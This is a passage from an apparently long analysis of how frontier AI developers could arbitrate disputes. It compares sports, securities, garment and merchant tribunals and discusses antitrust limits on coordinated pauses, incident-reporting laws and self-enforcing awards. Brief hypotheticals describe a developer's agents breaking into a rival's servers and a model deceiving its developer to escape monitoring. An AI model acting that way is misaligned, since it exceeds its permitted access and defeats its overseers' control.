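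A panel with 30 days to rule on an AI evaluation could make a similar mistake. The developers should let the panel reopen a decision within a limited time, perhaps two months, if someone finds a decisive record that was unavailable at the hearing.

Athletes have also argued repeatedly that CAS is too close to the sports bodies that appear before it. Elmar Gundel, a German rider banned after his horse failed a drug test, challenged the CAS ruling in Switzerland's highest court and lost in 1993. The court considered CAS independent enough of his opponent, the international equestrian federation. But it said that CAS's links to the IOC might be a problem if the IOC itself were a party, because the IOC provided almost all of CAS's money, could change its statutes and had considerable power over the choice of arbitrators.

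In response, the main sports bodies created the International Council of Arbitration for Sport in 1994 to manage CAS's finances and list of arbitrators. Larissa Lazutina and Olga Danilova, two Russian skiers disqualified for doping at the 2002 Winter Olympics, later challenged CAS's independence in a case that did involve the IOC. In 2003 the Swiss court held that CAS was now sufficiently independent of the IOC, and doubted that another body could settle international sports disputes as quickly and cheaply.

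The sports bodies still had a lot of influence. They chose 12 of the council's original 20 members, those 12 chose four more, and those 16 chose the last four. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein later made this influence central to her own challenge.

The International Skating Union banned Pechstein for two years in 2009, although she had not tested positive for a banned substance. Its evidence was the share of young red blood cells in her blood, which was about 3.5 per cent, above the normal maximum of 2.4 per cent. CAS accepted that doping was the likely cause. Pechstein blamed an inherited blood condition, and several specialists later supported her.

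A Munich appeal court ruled in 2015 that the skating union had abused its monopoly by making Pechstein accept arbitration at CAS, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed that ruling the next year. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that she had not accepted arbitration freely, because refusing would have ended her professional career. Most of the judges still considered CAS independent, but two disagreed. The European court also held that CAS had violated her right to a fair hearing by refusing to hold it in public. CAS then changed its rules so that athletes can usually obtain a public hearing in disciplinary cases. Germany's Constitutional Court revived her claim for damages in 2022, and she and the skating union settled in 2025.

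The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in August 2025, in a case involving the Belgian football club RFC Seraing. It held that courts in member states must be able to check whether CAS awards comply with fundamental principles of EU law.

Large developers that negotiated their own pact could hardly complain of this kind of pressure. But if a start-up had to accept the same procedure before it could rent chips, it would have an argument much like Pechstein's, and the founding developers would be unwise to control the list of arbitrators.

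### How well the comparisons fit frontier developers

| | Bangladesh Accord | Arbitration Forums | FINRA | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Clothing brands and trade unions | Insurers and companies that insure themselves | Securities firms, their staff and customers | Sports federations, athletes and clubs |
| What it covers | Factory repairs and their financing | Claims between insurers, with a compulsory limit | Business disputes | Doping, eligibility, transfers and other sports disputes |
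| Who decides | A joint committee, then arbitrators | Claims staff from other members | In disputes between firms, arbitrators from the industry | Arbitrators from a fixed list |
| Consequence of defying a ruling | Enforcement in a national court | Enforcement in court, or loss of membership | Suspension from the trade | Exclusion from competition |
| Cases | Two begun in 2016, both settled | More than 1.1 million a year | Thousands a year, few of them between two firms | Hundreds a year |
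| Main reason for joining | Public pressure after a disaster | Lower legal costs | Federal law | Access to competitions |

All of these schemes are imperfect comparisons because each has hundreds of members or more, while only six developers signed the White House accord in September 2026. Arbitration Forums can easily find a claims specialist who works for neither side, but a pact among six developers would have only four other companies to choose from, all of them competitors of both parties. Departures also matter more in a small group. The garment industry's Accord survived without Hugo Boss in Pakistan, but a pact to slow AI development might collapse if one of its six members left.

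Developers will probably have too few disputes to copy Arbitration Forums for most purposes. Claims for fee reductions after short computing outages suit that model best, since they could arise every month and engineers can check the logs. Developers could make arbitration compulsory for these claims up to perhaps $5 million and agree that the awards would not affect other disputes. Disagreements over safety thresholds would be rare, as arbitrations were under the Accord, which had two. FINRA is a better model for these because it maintains a procedure and a list of arbitrators that rival firms can use even if they seldom have disputes with each other.

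The stakes are also much higher for a developer. A brand that settles for $2.3 million may prefer paying to bad publicity, but SpaceX charges Anthropic more than $1 billion a month for computing power. A developer that expected to earn billions from releasing a model early would need a much stronger reason to obey a ruling. CAS is a closer comparison in this respect, since an athlete's whole career can depend on its decision. But athletes obey because the federations control the competitions.

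No private body can exclude a company from frontier AI the way FINRA and the sports federations can exclude one from their fields. Diamond and cotton traders can also shut out someone who defies an award, because they depend on trading with each other. The Accord and Arbitration Forums lack this power, since a clothing brand can buy shirts without joining the Accord and an insurer can sell policies without joining Arbitration Forums.

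Frontier developers depend on one another mainly for compute. Their suppliers could agree not to renew an expelled developer's leases, which would be a serious threat to a company without enough chips of its own. But the supplier would have to be willing to lose a customer. For SpaceX, that could mean losing Anthropic, which reportedly accounts for about a third of its revenue.

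## What do competition law and public duties rule out?

Compute suppliers that agreed with each other to refuse an expelled developer might break competition law. In the 1930s, American dress designers and textile makers formed a guild to stop shops from selling cheap copies of their designs. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and were fined if they supplied them anyway. The guild ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the US Supreme Court condemned the scheme, partly because of its "extra-judicial tribunals for determination and punishment of violations". Copying by shops was not a defence for the scheme, even if the designers' complaint about it was fair.

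Rivals can lawfully set up a tribunal, as insurers and stockbrokers have. Competition law applies mainly to the agreement the tribunal enforces.

### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements among rivals as illegal *per se* (in themselves), including those that do nothing except fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. In these cases, a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good.

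Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

A restraint usually qualifies for this more lenient test if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. Two developers that build a data centre together can limit how much of it each may use, but they can't use the project as a pretext to agree on what to charge for their chatbots. Holland & Knight considers the choice of test decisive for an agreement to slow AI development, because a court that applied the per se rule would be unlikely to consider any safety justification.

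Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. An association of American engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) expects courts to be similarly unwilling to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous. But he thinks they might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers.

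### Refunds, test results and pauses

Awarding damages for an outage carries little antitrust risk. If developer B must refund $1.2 million because developer A's chips were disconnected, nobody produces less or charges more as a result. A settlement is riskier if the two companies add terms that limit competition. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a drug company settled a patent lawsuit by paying a would-be competitor, which agreed to keep its cheaper version off the market for years. The Supreme Court held that the settlement could breach antitrust law even though it ended a real dispute. A and B would run the same risk if B waived fees that A owed in return for A delaying a model.

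Certifying a test result is riskier, because a company can lose customers over a bad result. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a safety code for boilers, and volunteers from industry help interpret it. In 1971 Hydrolevel was selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor, who sat on the relevant committee, helped arrange an official letter suggesting that such devices were unsafe. The competitor's salesmen then showed the letter to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

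An outside panel and agreed scoring rules, which a capability trigger needs anyway, would reduce this risk. It also helps if the panel only reports the score, because the certificate starts to work like an order to pause once a developer has to stop selling after a poor score.

The power to order a pause is the riskiest of the three under competition law. Rivals who agree to stop training are directly limiting output, and having an arbitrator enforce the agreement does not make it lawful. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view developers more favorably if they jointly funded safety research but set their own timelines.

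Felstead ranks the versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme by antitrust risk. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and so little basis for a lawsuit. A formal pact might well be illegal per se. The version with a mutual auditor falls in between. Each developer signs only with the auditor, which makes the scheme more defensible, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. Felstead adds that the terms that would make a pause hold, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

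Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Felstead's earlier paper lists, among others, joint safety testing, sharing information about incidents, pooling compute for safety work and setting technical standards. None of these requires a company to sell less. They can still raise competition problems if the companies exchange commercially sensitive information, such as the release date of an unfinished model.

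An illegal agreement is also hard to enforce. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a company sued on a contract can defend itself by showing that its promise breaches antitrust law. A developer that regretted agreeing to pause training could start again and use this defence against anyone who tried to enforce the agreement.

### The argument over a waiver

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as a first step. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the government to mediate, or at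 least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver that covered only conversations would let engineers compare test results, but it would not obviously let their companies agree to stop training.

Altman replied that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin giving people confidence in its safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman and Amodei disagree less than this suggests, because any developer can invite evaluators in without asking its rivals, and Amodei wanted the government's help mainly with his second step.

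Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the AI business of SpaceX) and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act and seeks an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan explains that they also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

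In his reply, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" but did not promise to do so. He did promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but that commitment limits nobody's output. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by several companies is not enough.

The complaint's allegations about private meetings may therefore matter more. The complaint alleges that company representatives had met regularly since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed on 15 September that three of the companies had been working together for weeks (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand records of what those meetings covered.

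The plaintiffs will also find it hard to prove a loss. They argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly, but concede that no effect on products has appeared yet. Still, the damages could be large. If 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 10 per cent less for a year, their loss is $240 million, which the law triples to $720 million. Each defendant is liable for the full amount and cannot make the others contribute unless they agreed beforehand to share it.

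Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. In early December it was unclear whether SpaceXAI could still insist on arbitration, and no ruling was known on whether the companies broke the law. The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

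According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation. American law generally protects rivals who lobby together. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty to pause are not conspiring. Amodei proposed a law along these lines on 30 November, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. A company may lawfully delay training if it decides alone, though the *Buist* plaintiffs could try to present the delay as part of the alleged agreement.

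Two existing laws offer partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. But it does not cover most agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a pause would. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further, giving companies a defence to antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved as necessary for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A pause could conceivably qualify, but only if the president wanted one, and Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax.

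Some critics oppose any exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that slowing down would protect established companies from newcomers. That objection is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow. Felstead, who favours some protection for safety work, also opposes a general exemption.

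### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that "limit or control" technical development. Agreements that breach it are void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to ten per cent of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement broke Article 101 even though it did not fix prices. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing it.

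Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any restriction, at least in principle. They must show that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. A shared safety test could meet all four conditions, but it would be hard to show that substantial competition remains during a pause by every leading developer.

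### Can arbitrators decide antitrust claims?

If one developer asks a tribunal to enforce a pause and another replies that the pact is illegal, the arbitrators can usually decide whether it is. American courts once reserved such questions for themselves. But in *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), a Puerto Rican car dealer accused Mitsubishi of dividing up markets, and the Supreme Court granted Mitsubishi's request to have arbitrators in Japan hear the claim. Lower courts later extended the rule to contracts within the United States.

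The Supreme Court relied on a second look, in which a judge asked to enforce the award can check that the arbitrators "took cognizance of the antitrust claims and actually decided them". In practice this check can be very light. In *Baxter v. Abbott* (2003), arbitrators ruled that a licence barred Baxter from selling a competing anaesthetic in the United States until 2006. Baxter argued that the award itself forced the companies to divide a market. A federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the award anyway, because the arbitrators had already considered and rejected that argument.

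European courts have more reason to examine arbitration awards closely. Benetton, the clothing company, had licensed Eco Swiss to make watches under its name, then ended the contract early. Arbitrators in the Netherlands ordered Benetton to pay damages. Benetton then argued that the licence had illegally divided the European market, a point nobody had raised during the arbitration. In *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Article 101 is a matter of public policy, so national courts that annul awards for breaching their own public policy must also annul awards that breach Article 101. The normal time limits for challenging an award still apply.

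A court in Chicago could therefore uphold an award that a court in Amsterdam would reject. Choosing a Swiss seat helps only partly. Switzerland's highest court decided in 2006 that competition law is not part of the public policy it uses to review awards, but a winner who needed to seize assets in the EU would still face the stricter check there.

An arbitration award binds only its parties, so the *Buist* plaintiffs and the US Justice Department could still challenge a pact that a tribunal had approved.

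### What a settlement cannot waive

Suppose developer A's agents break into developer B's servers and copy customers' data. A pays B $20 million, and both promise to keep everything secret. This settlement ends only B's claim, because B has no power to give up anyone else's.

Several laws would still require one or both companies to report what happened:

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Consequence of failing to report |
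|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident occurred | The state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
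| Illinois's Personal Information Protection Act | Without unreasonable delay after a breach of personal data | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 of them in the state | Liability under consumer fraud law |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Without undue delay after a serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

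The Illinois law is the most explicit about private deals, since it voids any waiver of its requirements. It covers ordinary data breaches, whatever caused them. A voluntary code for the EU's AI Act gives signatories between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

These laws don't cover every incident. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that only copied data might count if the model had deceived its own developer to escape monitoring, but only with evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. A and B should therefore not limit what they tell each other to incidents that meet the legal definition.

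Regulators can also investigate even if the developers settle. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue a restaurant chain on behalf of an employee who had agreed to arbitrate disputes with the chain, because the agency had not signed the agreement. The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. A tribunal's finding that the model was safe would not bind the Commission.

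Criminal law leaves even less room for a private deal. Breaking into a computer can be a federal crime, and prosecutors can bring charges even if the victim is satisfied. Under California law, B could commit a crime by knowingly taking A's money in exchange for concealing a crime.

If either company has shares listed in the United States, it generally has to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. A confidentiality clause should therefore say that it doesn't cover reports to regulators or the police.

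Customers whose data the agents copied can still sue, as can other outsiders with their own claims, such as the advocacy group that sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. In November, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. They argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). According to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, the nonprofits rely on the same law and argument about diverted resources as the group that sued OpenAI.

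The developers thus face one lawsuit that accuses them of slowing down together and another that asks a judge to make them stop. The two are less contradictory than they look, because a pause that a court imposed over the companies' objections would not be an agreement among them. But if the companies settled the nonprofits' case by all promising to pause, the *Buist* plaintiffs would probably call that promise an agreement too.

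The White House Accord of September 2026 adds commitments on internal controls and outside assessors to this list, but no enforceable duties. California does require large developers to describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, though it does not require them to hire any. An assessor's report under the accord could be useful evidence in an arbitration, and a company that falsely claimed to be complying might face a claim for misleading the public.

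The accord does not protect its signatories from antitrust law. Oil companies accused of raising petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about and approved their buying programme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not provided. The signatories could therefore face an antitrust problem if they met at the White House and agreed on a pause, though having each company hire its own assessor is unlikely to cause one.

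### Secrecy and public safety

Confidential arbitration can hide a danger from people who need to know about it. General Motors secretly settled claims over a faulty ignition switch before it recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths. A developer could pay one victim for a break-in while other companies remained exposed to the same fault. Reporting laws only partly solve this. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and publishes anonymised summaries once a year, which is too slow for a company that needs to fix its servers immediately.

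Tribunals can publish their awards with the secrets removed. FINRA puts its arbitration awards online. The ICC may publish an award two years after issuing it, but either party can object, and if there is a confidentiality agreement, the parties must first consent. Developers would need a stricter publication rule, because the loser will nearly always object and a two-year-old award might concern a model no longer in use.

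Even a strict rule misses many cases because they settle before there is an award to publish, as both Bangladesh Accord arbitrations did. Florida addresses part of the problem by refusing to enforce an agreement to the extent that it conceals a public hazard. AI developers could similarly agree in their contract that, within 30 days of an award or settlement, the institution running the case will publish which model was involved, what it did, the supporting evidence and what the developer must change. The institution could withhold model weights, trade secrets and customers' names. If the award described a software flaw that attackers could still use, the institution would warn affected companies at once and delay publishing the technical details for up to 90 days.

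A and B might dislike this rule, since privacy is one reason to choose arbitration. But a developer that wins benefits from publication, because it can prove that a neutral panel rejected the accusation.

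## Can a ruling hold without a court behind it?

A developer may obey a ruling that no court would enforce if defying it would leave it worse off than complying. Economists call an agreement that parties keep for this reason self-enforcing. The best-known model of such an agreement that includes a judge is about medieval trade fairs, and the diamond and cotton trades provide modern evidence.

### A judge with a list and no police

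In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from Flanders, Italy and elsewhere met at fairs in Champagne, France. They often promised to deliver goods or pay later, and a merchant who broke his promise might be in another country before anyone noticed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a judge could make such a merchant pay without being able to seize anything from him.

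In their model, each deal is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what one trader earns.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1 | −β |
| Trader cheats | α | 0 |

A trader earns more by cheating an honest partner than by being honest with him (α is more than 1), but two honest traders together earn more than a cheat and his victim. In a single deal, each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn nothing.

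In the model, no two traders meet twice, and a trader knows nothing about a new partner's past. Cheating therefore has no consequences, and everyone cheats. If everyone could see who had cheated before, a cheat's next partner could punish him, and honest trade could survive.

A judge who keeps records can restore honest trade. Each deal then has six steps:

1. Each trader can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
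2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can pay *C* to complain, but only if he consulted the judge at step 1.
4. The judge establishes the truth and, if the complaint is valid, orders the cheat to pay *J*.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* because he may have to sell goods or move money a long way.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently.

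Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat who doesn't pay earns nothing from then on. Write δ for the *discount factor*, which is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth today. Honesty is an equilibrium (no trader gains by departing from it while the others keep to it) if

(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)].

The left-hand side is the value of all future honest deals after the cost of consulting the judge. A judgment above that amount is too large, because the cheat would leave rather than pay it. A judgment can also be too small. It must cost the cheat at least α − 1, which is what he gained by cheating, and must bring the victim at least *C*, or nobody would complain.

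In the most demanding of the paper's numerical examples, cheating earns 7, consulting the judge costs a third, complaining costs 3, and the victim receives only half the value of any payment. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6, so the cheat would refuse to pay more than that. A judgment that costs him 6 barely works. It cancels what he gained over trading honestly and leaves the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint.

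The judge needs no force because the other traders do the punishing. They have their own reason to consult him, since a trader who hasn't done so can't complain if his partner cheats. By consulting the judge to protect himself, each trader also learns whom to avoid.

A dishonest judge could threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader who didn't bribe him. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may refuse to pay if they expect one bribe to lead to further demands and future trade is valuable enough. Their demanding example doesn't meet this condition, because cheating in it earns more than the limit of about 6.3. They thought it would be even harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real judgment. Developers could avoid both problems by having the tribunal publish its unpaid awards, so nobody has to rely on one person's answer.

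### What happened at the fairs

The Champagne fairs are a poor example of trade without courts. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that the counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. They also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate property, impose fines and imprison people. Foreign merchants could also take cases to town courts, and sometimes did. Milgrom and colleagues had already noted that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating, and they presented their model as a simplification that did not describe any particular place.

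Other historians doubt that medieval merchants had a common private law. Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, argues that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, and that brokers helped merchants cope with local differences. In *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), Kadens argues that local governments also protected merchants' rights.

Defenders of private merchant law have replied. *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market* (Benson, 2010) argues that such law develops wherever commerce does, from colonial America to cyberspace. *One More Time With Feeling* rejects the objection that private arbitration has always depended on state courts. But both arguments concern trade in general. Even if they are right, the merchants in Champagne had courts with real power, so the model is better evidence that a judge without force could succeed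 than that such a judge actually did.

The counts did sometimes face the problem in the model, because their courts had no power abroad. In 1242–3, men from the Italian city of Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs. The count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. He had this leverage because he controlled access to the fairs, where Piacenza's merchants wanted to trade.

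### Diamonds and cotton

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. They handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Members had to take their diamond disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, who heard about 150 complaints a year and decided 30 to 40 of them, while most of the rest settled.

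The arbitrators ruled within ten days of a hearing and gave no written reasons. A loser who wanted to appeal had to deposit the full amount of the award in cash or security. If he paid promptly, the club kept the dispute secret. If he had not complied within ten working days, the club posted his photograph in the clubroom and informed the other diamond exchanges in a federation of 20. Each exchange had agreed to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed. Bernstein thought the publicity could ruin a dealer almost at once.

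The club could also expel a member, but it preferred suspension because a suspended dealer still wants to return, while an expelled one has nothing more to lose and may sue.

Cotton merchants have a similar system. According to *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001), the Memphis Cotton Exchange had 90 member firms, which typically handled about three quarters of the American cotton trade. Each year the exchange's board appointed seven arbitrators, who heard witnesses. Between 1978 and 1991, cases took 39 days on average, and the longest took 84.

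Disputes between merchants and textile mills went to a separate board with two arbitrators, one from each side's trade association. The board decided cases only from documents, with the parties' names removed. From 1975 to 1996 it heard 28 cases, and the two arbitrators never needed a third to break a tie. They applied precise written rules and paid little attention to fairness or custom, which probably made agreement easier.

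Merchants who defied an award risked expulsion, which the associations publicised widely. Bernstein found that this usually made them pay unless they were bankrupt or close to it. The mills' association did not expel anyone, but news of an unpaid award spread quickly. Merchants then refused to supply a mill that had not paid, charged it more, or demanded cash before delivery.

Courts remained available in both the diamond and cotton trades. A winner could turn an award into a court judgment, and a diamond dealer who made the winner do this owed an extra 15 per cent for legal costs. Courts also held members to their promise to arbitrate. So it is hard to know how well either system would work if the loser could safely ignore the courts. One piece of evidence is that lawsuits were also rare between diamond dealers who did not belong to the club and could not count on its arbitration. Bernstein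 concluded that dealers kept their word mainly because they feared for their reputations, though she relied partly on what dealers told her about themselves.

The courts also limited what the club could do. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, who published a list of diamond prices, officially for disparaging the trade to the press. Bernstein reports that the real reason was the price list. Rapaport sued, federal competition officials investigated the club, and he eventually returned as a member. Afterwards the club would not expel anyone for defying an award until a court had confirmed it.

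The expulsion had also failed to drive Rapaport out of the industry. Dealers avoid a person who doesn't pay his debts because they might be his next victim, but Rapaport had not cheated anyone.

### What makes the loser comply?

A developer that loses in arbitration will compare what it would lose by obeying the award with what it would lose by refusing. Let *A* be its loss from obeying, *B* the deposit it forfeits if it refuses, and *v* the value to it of continued cooperation in each period.

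If the loser obeys, it gives up *A* but keeps its deposit, and cooperation continues. That cooperation is worth δ*v* in the next period, δ²*v* in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). If the loser refuses, it saves *A* but forfeits both the deposit and the future cooperation. It therefore obeys if

*A* ≤ *B* + δ*v*/(1 − δ).

With no deposit, this is the condition under which a cheater pays the judgment in the trade-fair model, where *v* is 1 − *Q* and *A* is *f*(*J*).

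Suppose *v* is $20 million a quarter and δ is 0.95. Future cooperation is worth 0.95 × 20/0.05 = $380 million, so the loser would pay an award of $100 million without any deposit. If there is also a 20 per cent chance each quarter that the relationship will end for some other reason, the effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Future cooperation is then worth 0.76 × 20/0.24, or about $63 million, and the same award requires a deposit of about $37 million.

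A known end date causes a different problem, because in the final quarter neither side has any future cooperation to lose. Each expects the other to stop cooperating then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. A deposit prevents this if it is large enough to keep both sides cooperating in the final quarter.

*v* is easy to overestimate. Bernstein measures a diamond dealer's reputation by the future profit he would lose without it, minus whatever he could make up elsewhere. If SpaceX could replace Anthropic as easily as it has claimed, it would lose only the difference between Anthropic's price and the next customer's, plus the cost of switching. The shortage of compute would therefore make SpaceX less likely to obey a ruling and Anthropic more likely to, because Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips.

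### Six developers instead of 2,000 dealers

Frontier developers hardly need a judge to keep a list of defaulters. If one of six refused to pay an award, the other five would know within a day, though they would find it harder to act on that information.

The trade-fair model has an infinite number of traders, so a trader who refuses to deal with one of them still has plenty of others to trade with. A developer that boycotted a defaulter would lose one of only five possible partners, perhaps the one whose chips it was using. A joint boycott might also break competition law, as the dress designers' boycott did.

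Rapaport's case suggests another difficulty. A developer that broke a limit on training might still be a reliable supplier of chips. Its customers would have little commercial reason to leave, so they would have to do it purely to uphold the pact. A developer that failed to deliver chips it had been paid for would be easier to isolate, because it could do the same to any other customer.

In the trade-fair model, the judge always discovers the truth once somebody complains. But if a developer's breach is hidden, its rivals may not know that they have anything to complain about. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of an ending, future cooperation and the deposit can together support an award of $100 million. If the chance that anyone proves a particular breach is one in four, the expected penalty is $25 million, so a breach worth $30 million to the developer is profitable.

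To deter it, the tribunal would have to be able to impose $120 million, which requires a deposit of about $57 million instead of $37 million. Raising the chance of proof from 25 to 30 per cent would also deter it. Developers may therefore find it cheaper to pay for better logs or more inspectors than to tie up more money in deposits.

A developer might believe that its next model would give it a decisive lead, after which it would no longer need its rivals' chips, warnings or test results. For that developer, *v* is zero and only the deposit gives it a reason to comply. If obeying an order to pause would cost it $5 billion in expected profit, the deposit would have to be $5 billion. Even that might not be enough if the developer thought the lead was worth much more than the profit it forecast.

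Diamond dealers face a small version of this problem when one stone is worth more than a dealer's reputation. They usually sell the largest stones at public auction, which Bernstein explains partly as a way to reduce the temptation to cheat. Developers could try to keep each temptation small, for example by agreeing to increase the size of their training runs in small steps, with an inspection before each one. A single breach would then be unlikely to produce a decisive lead, but a developer that could train in secret might take several steps at once.

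### Who holds the money or the machines?

If future cooperation is not valuable enough to make developers comply with a ruling, they can put something else at risk. Whoever holds it must be willing to give it up when the tribunal says so.

| Arrangement | Who holds the asset | How the holder could defect | What deters the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | A bank or other neutral custodian | By refusing to release the money | Its licence, its other clients and its local courts |
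| Bond | A bank or insurer that has promised to pay | By disputing that payment is due | The same, plus a contract that requires payment on demand |
| Reciprocal access | Each developer, which controls something the other needs | By cutting off access without a ruling | The prospect of losing its own access |
| Automatic payment | Whoever makes the next payment or runs the payment software | By withholding the money or changing the software | The other side's power to stop supplying chips, or a neutral operator's reputation |

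A *cash deposit* still requires a court, but only one with power over the bank. Two developers whose home countries would not enforce each other's rulings could use a bank in a third country, as Iran did in 1981 when it funded an account in the Netherlands to pay awards to Americans. The developers should instruct the bank to pay when it receives an award signed by the tribunal, without examining the dispute. The bank's own government could still freeze the account.

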